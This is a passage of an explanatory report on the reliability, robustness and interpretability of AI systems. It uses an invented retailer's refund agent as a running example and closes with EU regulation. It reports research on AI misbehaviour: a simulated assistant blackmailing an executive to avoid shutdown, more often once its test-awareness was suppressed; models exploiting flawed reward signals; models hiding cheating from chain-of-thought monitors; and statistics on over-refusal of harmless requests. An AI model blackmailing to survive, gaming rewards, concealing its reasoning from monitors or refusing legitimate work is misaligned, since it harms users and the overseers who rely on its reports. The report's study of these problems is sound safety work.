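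The same experiments show that the lens can mislead, because a concept can appear in it without driving the output. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, chose Victor Hugo, but it continued the passage in Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks. If the lens showed "late" just before the agent refused the refund on the vase, an engineer would still need a replacement test to show that lateness was the reason. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts when the researchers prevented it from using these representations at all.

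One result affects how much to trust tests before launch. In a simulation where Sonnet 4.5, acting as an AI assistant, could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the components for a list of such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still declined in the great majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds, but part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. Evaluators could not have learned this from the original 180 runs.

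Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching these representations is enough to monitor a model. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and its list doesn't show how those concepts are connected, so "refund", "customer" and "refuse" may all appear without showing who refused what. Some of its readings make no sense. Behaviour that training has made routine may bypass the representations, and the researchers can't yet predict which tasks this will affect. Refund decisions under a fixed policy could be among them.

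This work is mostly Anthropic's study of its own models, but it has some outside support. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. His contribution appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), which Anthropic commissioned. A retailer that runs a model with public weights could try the lens itself, but one that rents a model through an online interface has no access to the vectors and would have to rely on the provider.

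### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This is the most convenient evidence about why an agent did something, because anyone with access can read it, but it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

Explanations that a model gives afterwards are doubtful for the same reason. Dehaene and colleagues mention a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had done so. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two results. When asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

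To test whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reports what influenced its answer, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the answer changes to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the reasoning should mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The team also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

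The retailer could add "I have 50,000 followers" to 500 customer messages and check whether the agent's decisions change. If 40 decisions change and the agent mentions the followers in its reasoning for only 10 of them, an auditor who relied on the reasoning would miss the influence in up to 30 cases. Some of those decisions might have changed on any rerun, so the retailer also has to run the original messages twice and count how many decisions change by chance.

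These are old models, and newer ones don't necessarily have more faithful reasoning. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI had a second model, the monitor, read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra had taken, or whether its work had some measurable property, such as cheating on a coding task. OpenAI's score depends on two rates, the share of real cases that the monitor catches and the share of innocent ones that it clears. One such score, the squared geometric mean, is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% gets 0.72, and one that flags everything gets zero.

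Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most reasoning lengths. This was mainly because it wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing, so the monitor had less text to examine. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but not in every case. In a set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. This is more worrying for an auditor than a short or empty record, which looks incomplete.

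The monitor generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when it could see everything, but it did better when it saw only actions and final answers, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint. OpenAI released Astra because other tests found it more likely than its predecessor to respect safety limits. But such findings are harder to check when a model is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

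According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers put their names to a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can compute more without writing more. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard. OpenAI is quite confident that the design is not why Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Whatever the cause, a retailer that uses written reasoning as a safeguard has to retest that safeguard when the model changes.

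### What a log can and cannot show

A log records the customer's message, the version of the model, the documents it retrieved, the tools it used and the reply. Traceability is the ability to follow that record from an outcome back to its inputs. Neither shows why the agent made a decision. Saving the agent's written reasoning in the log doesn't make that reasoning a more accurate account of how the agent reached its decision.

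In the case of the vase, the log shows that the agent retrieved two versions of the refund policy, the current one with a 30-day limit and an old one with a 14-day limit. This does not establish that the old version caused the refusal. The agent might have followed the current version and refused because it misread "cracked" or confused the order with another.

The retailer can test whether the old policy document caused the refusal by replaying the request. Its engineers run the agent 20 times with exactly the input it received that day and 20 times with only the old policy removed. If the agent refuses 19 times with the policy and once without it, the policy very probably caused the refusal. If the agent keeps refusing without the policy, the engineers can rule out that explanation and test the next one.

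This experiment helps all four people. The developer can remove the document and search the logs for other requests that retrieved it. The auditor knows that the retailer's claim about its policy was false. The customer can dispute the decision because the agent applied the wrong time limit. The claims investigator can trace the loss to the retailer's document store rather than a fault in the model, which may affect who pays.

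To replay a decision, the engineers need the same model version and settings, and logs containing the full text of everything the agent read and the replies its tools gave at the time, because the order database will have changed since. They can use a log that records only "refund refused, outside return period" to count refusals, but not to explain why the agent refused a particular refund.

### What an assessor can ask for

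Interpretability has no accepted score, so an insurer cannot require, say, 0.8. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to compare a model that relies on a few features with one that relies on a few typical examples, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still calls the term ill-defined nine years later. An assessor can instead ask the retailer for a specific claim, a test of it, and the result that would refute it.

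| Claim | Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent applies only the current policy | Replays in which only the policy document changes | Decisions that follow an old version |
| A customer's name doesn't affect the decision | The 3,000 cases rerun with the names exchanged, and rerun unchanged | More changed decisions with new names, or changes that mostly harm one group |
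| Explanations help staff spot errors | Predictions on 60 failures and 60 successes, with and without explanations | Similar scores in both groups |
| Written reasoning reveals improper influences | Irrelevant remarks added to messages | Changed decisions whose reasoning omits the remark |

The comparison in the second row needs the unchanged rerun because the agent's decisions vary by chance. If 30 of the 3,000 decisions change in the unchanged rerun and 33 change with new names, the difference is well within chance. If 90 change with new names, the names almost certainly matter. The test requires no access to the model's internals, and it can show that names affect decisions but not how.

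Other claims need more access to check. Outsiders who can only send messages to a model, like the fourth team in the auditing experiment, may be unable to verify a provider's claim that it has no hidden tendency to favour refusals. The assessor can ask whether anyone independent has examined the model, and what they could see. Even specialists don't always get full access. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, Apollo Research measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. According to OpenAI, Apollo compared that rate with GPT-5.5's because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

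Sometimes the assessor can get a better answer from a simpler part of the system. If the retailer has restricted the lookup tool as described earlier, the assessor can check whether the agent could disclose another customer's data by reading the rule that enforces the restriction, without having to interpret the language model. That rule may be a few lines of code, which the assessor can read in full.

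## Choosing between the properties when they conflict

Making a system more robust or easier to understand can make it less accurate, and a firm must then decide which it needs more. It should first check how good the evidence for the conflict is. Some conflicts follow mathematically from stated assumptions. Others have appeared in experiments on particular systems and may not occur in different ones. People often just assume a conflict. *FrameShield* (2025) presents a detector of unusual events in video that lost some accuracy on ordinary footage when its developers trained it to resist attacks. *FrameShield* calls the trade-off "intrinsic to robust optimization in general" and cites earlier work, but that work proves a conflict only for a certain kind of data.

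### A proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict

The proof comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. To see how it works, take the retailer's photo classifier again, with $y=+1$ for damaged goods and $y=-1$ for undamaged ones. Suppose it sees one strong feature, which is right with probability $p = 0.95$, and $d = 10{,}000$ weak features that are barely related to the answer:

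$$x_1=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1),\quad \eta=0.03$$

One weak feature is nearly useless, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise and gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.06, the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on it is right less than 1% of the time. The same shift hardly changes the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1.

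A cleverer classifier can't escape this. After the attack, most photos of damaged goods have a strong feature that indicates damage and weak ones that indicate none. The same combination occurs naturally in the 5% of undamaged goods whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary photos can afford to get at most a fifth of those natural cases wrong, so it must side with the weak features in the other four fifths. It can't tell the attacked photos from the natural ones, so the attack fools it at least four fifths of the time, and its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if $\delta$ is the error rate on ordinary inputs,

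$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier that settles for 96% on ordinary photos could reach 76% under attack.

The result holds only if no feature is both hard to alter and more than 95% accurate. If the hard-to-alter feature were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could rely on it alone and be both accurate and robust.

### Choosing a weight for robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into a setting that engineers can adjust. They split the error rate under attack into two parts:

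$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right, but so narrowly that a permitted change would flip the answer. Their training method, TRADES, minimises a loss with a term for each:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\left[L\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\frac1\lambda\max_{x'\text{ near }x}L\bigl(f(x),f(x')\bigr)\right]$$

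The first term penalises wrong answers. For the second, the training software searches for the slightly altered input $x'$ on which the model's output differs most from its output on $x$, and penalises the difference. Raising the weight $1/\lambda$ favours robustness. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, the results were:

| Weight on robustness ($1/\lambda$) | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Accuracy under attack |
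|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the value from 0.1 to 1 lowers ordinary accuracy by about 4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers ordinary accuracy by another 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ordinary accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the whole range, probably because the task is easier. The size of the conflict therefore varies with the task, even when the training method is the same.

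### Whether better training would remove it

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict comes from current training methods and not from the images. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest image of a different class in four standard datasets. Apart from a handful of duplicates and noisy images, the smallest distances were at least three times the size of the usual attack. They also proved that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that no change of up to $r$ can fool. It picks the class with the closest member. The data in Tsipras and colleagues' proof don't meet this condition, because the classes overlap.

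The proof shows that such a classifier exists but not how to train one, and it applies to new photos only if they are as well separated as the old ones. Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On photos of house numbers, TRADES with dropout reached 94.1% accuracy on ordinary images and 62.4% under attack, while the best ordinary model reached 96.7% and 1.5%. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped much less, and a gap of at least seven points in ordinary accuracy remained.

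More data may help too. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found that robust training on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy less as the training set grew. They also studied robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra unlabelled data and the robust model learns to agree with it. They proved that this removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy for linear regression without noise. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the reverse effect of data, with robust training helping accuracy when examples were scarce and hurting it when they were plentiful. Both can be right if the loss of accuracy first grows with more data and later shrinks, but neither paper establishes that.

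Raghunathan and colleagues add that people recognise slightly altered photos without any loss of accuracy, so at least one robust and accurate classifier exists. But Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) showed people the altered photos that fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy under attack would also level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the altered photos no longer looked like their original class. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from a faulty test. Their model scored 74%, and they calculated that reaching the human level by scale alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, 2025) also found slow returns across 36 vision models. Ten times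 more data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%.

### What robustness costs now

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same model would have been without robust training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, worked this out for 186 image classifiers published between 2018 and 2024 by comparing each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

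| Test | Robust models | Average loss of ordinary accuracy (points) | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small total change | 20 | 3.5 | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small change to every pixel | 98 | 7.6 | 53.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 30 | 8.5 | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 38 | 17.5 | 32.1% |

About half the comparisons use a related design because no figure exists for the exact one. Among exact matches, the average losses range from 4 to 14 points. Two robust models slightly beat their ordinary counterparts.

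Robust models have become much more accurate, both on ordinary photos and under attack. In 2019, a TRADES model scored 84.9% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos and 56.4% under attack. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison scores 93.6% and 75.3%. Much of the early conflict between accuracy and robustness was evidently due to the methods of the time, as Yang and colleagues argued. Nobody has shown that better methods will remove the rest, and the best standard model still scores 99.5% on ordinary photos.

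Whether robustness is worth 5.9 points depends on how often attacks happen. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked photo, as one did in Yang and colleagues' tests, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the photos. If they alter 1%, a successful attack has to do about eight times as much damage as an ordinary mistake before the robust model is the better choice.

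### Filters that turn away honest customers

In language models, this conflict usually takes the form of over-refusal, in which a model or filter that blocks more attacks also blocks more legitimate requests. For the OR-Bench benchmark, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. This correlation describes the models of the time, and a better filter can block more attacks while refusing fewer legitimate requests.

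For example, Anthropic reported in January 2025 that filters meant to stop its Claude model from helping with weapons had cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance, and the system needed almost a quarter more computing. A year later Anthropic reported that an improved version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed far less computing. Two of the filters in Ma and colleagues' 2026 tests were much more disruptive, stopping agents from completing a quarter to a half of their ordinary tasks.

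The difference matters a great deal to the retailer, whose figures are all invented. A filter that wrongly blocked 0.38% of 200,000 requests would stop 760 customers a year. Refusing them outright would cost $45,600 if all their claims were valid, while passing them to staff at $4 each would cost $3,040. A filter that blocked a quarter of requests would send 50,000 to staff and cost $200,000, nearly as much as all the agent's wrong refunds. Anthropic's filters are designed to detect something different from refund fraud, so the retailer has to measure the rate on its own 3,000 cases.

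### Readable models and accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that the most commonly assumed conflict, between interpretability and accuracy, is often absent for tabular data. Each column in such data has a meaning, such as a customer's age or number of orders. In her experience, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on this data once analysts have prepared it properly. Many different models often fit a dataset almost equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is readable. A readable model also exposes faults in the data, and fixing them can make the final model more accurate.

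Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending and that can use more than 100 facts about a person. A short list of rules does about as well. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. But reoffending is hard to predict by any method, so a complex model could not have done much better. The example shows that a complex model can be no more accurate than a simple one, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

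Insurers have argued the opposite. In *Promoting Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, a report for the Geneva Association, Keller (2020) writes that making complex models more interpretable often reduces their benefits. The report describes a motor insurer whose machine learning predicted claims considerably better than traditional pricing models, but it gives no figures, and the traditional models are of a fairly rigid type. A comparison with the best interpretable model would be fairer. Keller also concedes that very complex models may add little.

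Researchers have since made that comparison. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with an additive model, which gives each fact its own curve and adds up the results. It separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as well as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. These results support Rudin fairly well, but an additive model with 50 curves is readable only one curve at a time, and it may also take more skill to build. Neither study covers free text, where no readable model performs nearly as well as a large language model.

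The refund agent uses both kinds of data, so it suits the design described earlier, in which a language model extracts the facts and a written rule decides. Suppose this version gets 66 of the 3,000 cases wrong instead of 60. Chance could easily produce that difference. Even if it were real, it would mean 400 more wrong refunds a year, which would cost the retailer at most about $24,000 in exchange for decisions that staff and customers can check.

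### The price of readable reasoning

Keeping a model's written reasoning useful for monitoring also involves trade-offs, some of them in training. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model that read its reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the model in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the penalty was strong enough, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in its reasoning.

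The team concluded that developers who leave the reasoning alone may face a "monitorability tax". They give up a training signal that might improve behaviour in the short run, and the reasoning may be unfit to show to customers. Whoever runs the model can also bear part of this tax. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but uses more computing. If this added two cents to each refund request, the retailer would pay $4,000 a year. All this evidence comes from one company's experiments, and the size of the tax for other models is unknown. A retailer that rents its model can't choose how the provider trains it, but can ask whether the provider penalised the content of its reasoning.

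### When one change helps two properties

Robust training can make a classifier easier to understand. Tsipras and colleagues drew saliency maps for ordinary and robustly trained networks. The maps for ordinary networks looked like noise, while those for robust networks followed edges and other features that people notice. This is probably because robust training makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes that people also ignore, so it has to rely on features people can see. When the researchers altered photos heavily enough to make a robust network misclassify them, the altered photos often looked like the wrong class to people too. The researchers call these experiments exploratory. A clear map still has to pass the tests described earlier.

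Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but consistency often did not. They also note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. A retailer whose staff approve each refund could therefore reasonably choose the larger model, but one whose agent pays refunds itself would first need to check how often repeated runs give different results.

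### The refund agent: the limit first, then the sum

The retailer applies its limit of two disclosures a year before it compares costs. Suppose that letting the agent search all orders would help it with gifts and prevent 1,000 wrong refunds, worth $60,000, but cause ten disclosures, which cost $50,000 at $5,000 each. The change would save the retailer $10,000, but only by exposing the private information of people who never agreed to this, and the $5,000 estimate is little better than a guess.

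The sum is also unreliable until the limit is met. As calculated earlier, the clean test doesn't rule out disclosures costing up to $1 million a year, far more than any saving on refunds. Sending doubtful refunds to staff wouldn't help much, because the agent can assign high confidence to a refund and still attach the wrong customer's details. The retailer can compare the remaining versions of the agent only after the restriction on the lookup tool has passed its tests.

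The deployer must still choose how many of the agent's decisions to hand to staff, starting with the least confident. Suppose that handing over 10% of requests prevents half of the 4,000 wrong refunds a year, which cost $60 each, and handing over 20% prevents three quarters.

| Share sent to staff | Cost at $4 each | Wrong refunds prevented | Saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80,000 | 2,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 |
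| 20% | $160,000 | 3,000 | $180,000 | $20,000 |

The 20% option makes fewer mistakes and still pays for itself, but it is the worse choice on cost. Its second 20,000 referrals cost $80,000 and prevent only 1,000 wrong refunds, worth $60,000. Since a referral costs $4 and a mistake costs $60, a referral saves money only when the chance of a mistake is above one in 15. On average, that chance is one in ten for the first 20,000 cases and only one in 20 for the next 20,000. To apply this rule case by case, the retailer needs confidence figures that are well calibrated, not just good at ranking cases.

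The choice to send 10% of cases to staff holds despite the uncertainty in the agent's error rate. If the agent makes 3,100 wrong refunds a year, the low end of the test's interval, sending 10% gains a net $13,000, while sending 20% loses about $20,000. At the high end, 5,100 wrong refunds, sending 10% gains $73,000 and sending 20% gains $69,500. The choice is more sensitive to staff errors. If staff get 2% of the referred cases wrong, the gain from sending 10% falls to $16,000, and sending 20% loses $28,000.

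## What regulators require before a system may be used

The retailer's lowest-cost option is to let the refund agent decide most requests and send the 10% it is least confident about to staff (the retailer and all its figures are invented). Before switching the agent on, the retailer has to check whether the law allows this. Most AI systems need no official approval, and the duties that do exist depend more on what a system is for than on how well it works. In the European Union, software that ranks job applicants will face strict requirements and software that recommends films faces almost none, however well either works.

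To prevent harm, regulators want evidence before launch that a system is reliable and robust. They also require reasons for a system's decisions so that people can contest them, which means someone has to be able to interpret the system. Finally, they require records so that outsiders can verify a company's claims about these properties.

### Which systems the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. Chatbots and some other systems must disclose that they are AI, and most of the rest face few requirements. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that the law directly requires only high-risk systems to be accurate.

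A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. Annex I of the Act lists product laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk if those laws require an outside safety assessment of a product and the system is either that product or one of its safety components. Annex III lists purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement, and the pricing of life and health insurance.

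The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and will apply even if the standards are late again. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender therefore has a reason to launch a credit-scoring model in November 2027 rather than January 2028, though the exemption won't last long if developers keep redesigning the model.

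Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system with a purpose listed in Annex III can still avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. This exception is narrow. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation can't count as merely preparatory under the European Commission's draft guidelines, and a system that profiles people can't use the exception at all. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) adds that having a person formally make the final decision won't necessarily exempt a system. A lender that asked an employee to click "approve" on every score would probably still have a high-risk system. The guidance could change, since the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's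 Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What the provider must show

The Act calls the company that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. These four articles bear most directly on the three properties:

| Article | What it requires | Who benefits | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions that state the purpose, the tested accuracy and robustness, the known limits and how to interpret outputs | Deployer | Interpretability, and information on the other two |
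| 14 | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Staff who oversee it | Interpretability |
| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Everyone the system affects | Reliability and robustness |
| 86 | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Person affected | Interpretability |

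Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to stay consistently accurate throughout their lives, which is close to what engineers mean by reliability, though the article doesn't use that word. It also requires protection against attacks, including attempts to corrupt training data.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing an AI system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts 12 requirements in this article and links eight of them to risks specific to AI, such as this one. The article doesn't include a test of whether oversight works. A provider could create one by mixing 50 wrong decisions in with correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones staff approve. If they approve 40, the oversight isn't preventing much harm.

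The provider shows that its system meets these requirements through a conformity assessment. It writes technical documentation, sets up a quality management system, checks both against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules. For most purposes in Annex III, the provider does the whole assessment itself. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant standards. Annex I products follow the procedure in their own product law, which often also involves an outside assessor.

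A bank that builds a credit-scoring model does not have to prove to any outsider that the model is accurate before using it. An authority can demand the model's documentation later, and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

### Standards in place of thresholds

Article 15 doesn't state how accurate or robust a system must be. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise it for giving no parameters, metrics or thresholds, but they also show why one number couldn't suit every system. A provider has to specify which aspect of performance must hold up, and against what changes. "95% accurate" would mean different things for a video filter and a shoplifting detector. A filter that selects safe videos for children should let nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks some harmless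 videos. A system for spotting shoplifters may raise false alarms if that is necessary to catch most thieves.

Article 9 of the Act requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The retailer likewise set its limits before the test. But a provider can choose lenient thresholds, and they may go unchallenged until an authority reads the file or someone sues.

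Harmonised standards are supposed to provide the rest. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write them at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard and submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

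The standards are well behind schedule. A presentation from the Council of the European Union shows that the deadline slipped from April 2025 to August 2026. The first standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). It covers quality management, and following it creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Article 17 concerns how a company organises its work, so following the standard creates no presumption that a system is accurate or robust. The risk management standard was still a draft in May 2026, as the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows, and the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists the "AI trustworthiness framework" as still in development.

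To save time, CEN and CENELEC allowed some standards to skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A provider could therefore gain a presumption of conformity by following a standard with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints office, also called for more openness about how the standards are developed in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

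Until more standards are available, providers have to justify their own tests. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist covering whether providers have looked for approved benchmarks and explained any use of different ones. A system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital elements. A provider of an AI agent would still be wise to test for prompt injection separately, because many published defences failed against adaptive attacks.

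### Reasons that a person can contest

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the check worked. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in February 2025 (case C-203/22).

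The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Providing a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that telling people how much different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

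The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the refund agent refuses the refund on the cracked vase because it retrieved an old policy, a fluent message about "unusual activity" would not comply. A better message would say, "You claimed 20 days after delivery and our limit is 14 days. We would have paid if you had claimed within 14 days." The customer could reply that the current limit is 30 days. The retailer can check the message by rerunning the request with a delivery date less than 14 days before the claim. A list of Shapley values might not give the customer anything so definite to dispute.

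This right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. It is debatable whether refusing a $60 refund qualifies, because the sum is small but the customer may have a legal right to the money. A retailer with customers in the EU should assume that the right applies to the 90% of requests that no employee sees, since the explanation costs little to provide.

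Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system. The Digital Omnibus postponed parts of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Probably no one can use it yet, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

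### Liability for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless.

Proving a defect in a neural network could be nearly impossible for an outsider, so the directive makes it easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions,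 but it may struggle to do so if it can't explain what its system did. An opaque system is therefore a legal risk for the manufacturer, even if it works as well as one it can explain.

The refund agent is largely outside the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files. A purely financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim. A customer who wrongly loses a $60 refund would instead rely on contract or consumer law, and one whose order details went to a stranger would rely on the GDPR, which has its own right to compensation.

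Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but the directive alone doesn't impose duties on private companies. Countries may choose whether a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. A company that sells AI products therefore has to check the law in every country where it sells them.

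### Medical devices, banks and insurers

Medical regulators can ask for numerical evidence of accuracy because the tasks are narrow and doctors can usually establish the right answer. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Before testing it in a trial of 900 patients, its developers set targets of detecting at least 85% of cases and clearing at least 82.5% of patients without the disease. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true rate could still be below the target, but the trial provides much firmer evidence than a requirement for "an appropriate level of accuracy" would.

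European law on medical devices requires software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". A notified body assesses devices that pose more than a low risk. From August 2028, many AI devices will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission limit any of these requirements that duplicate protections in product law.

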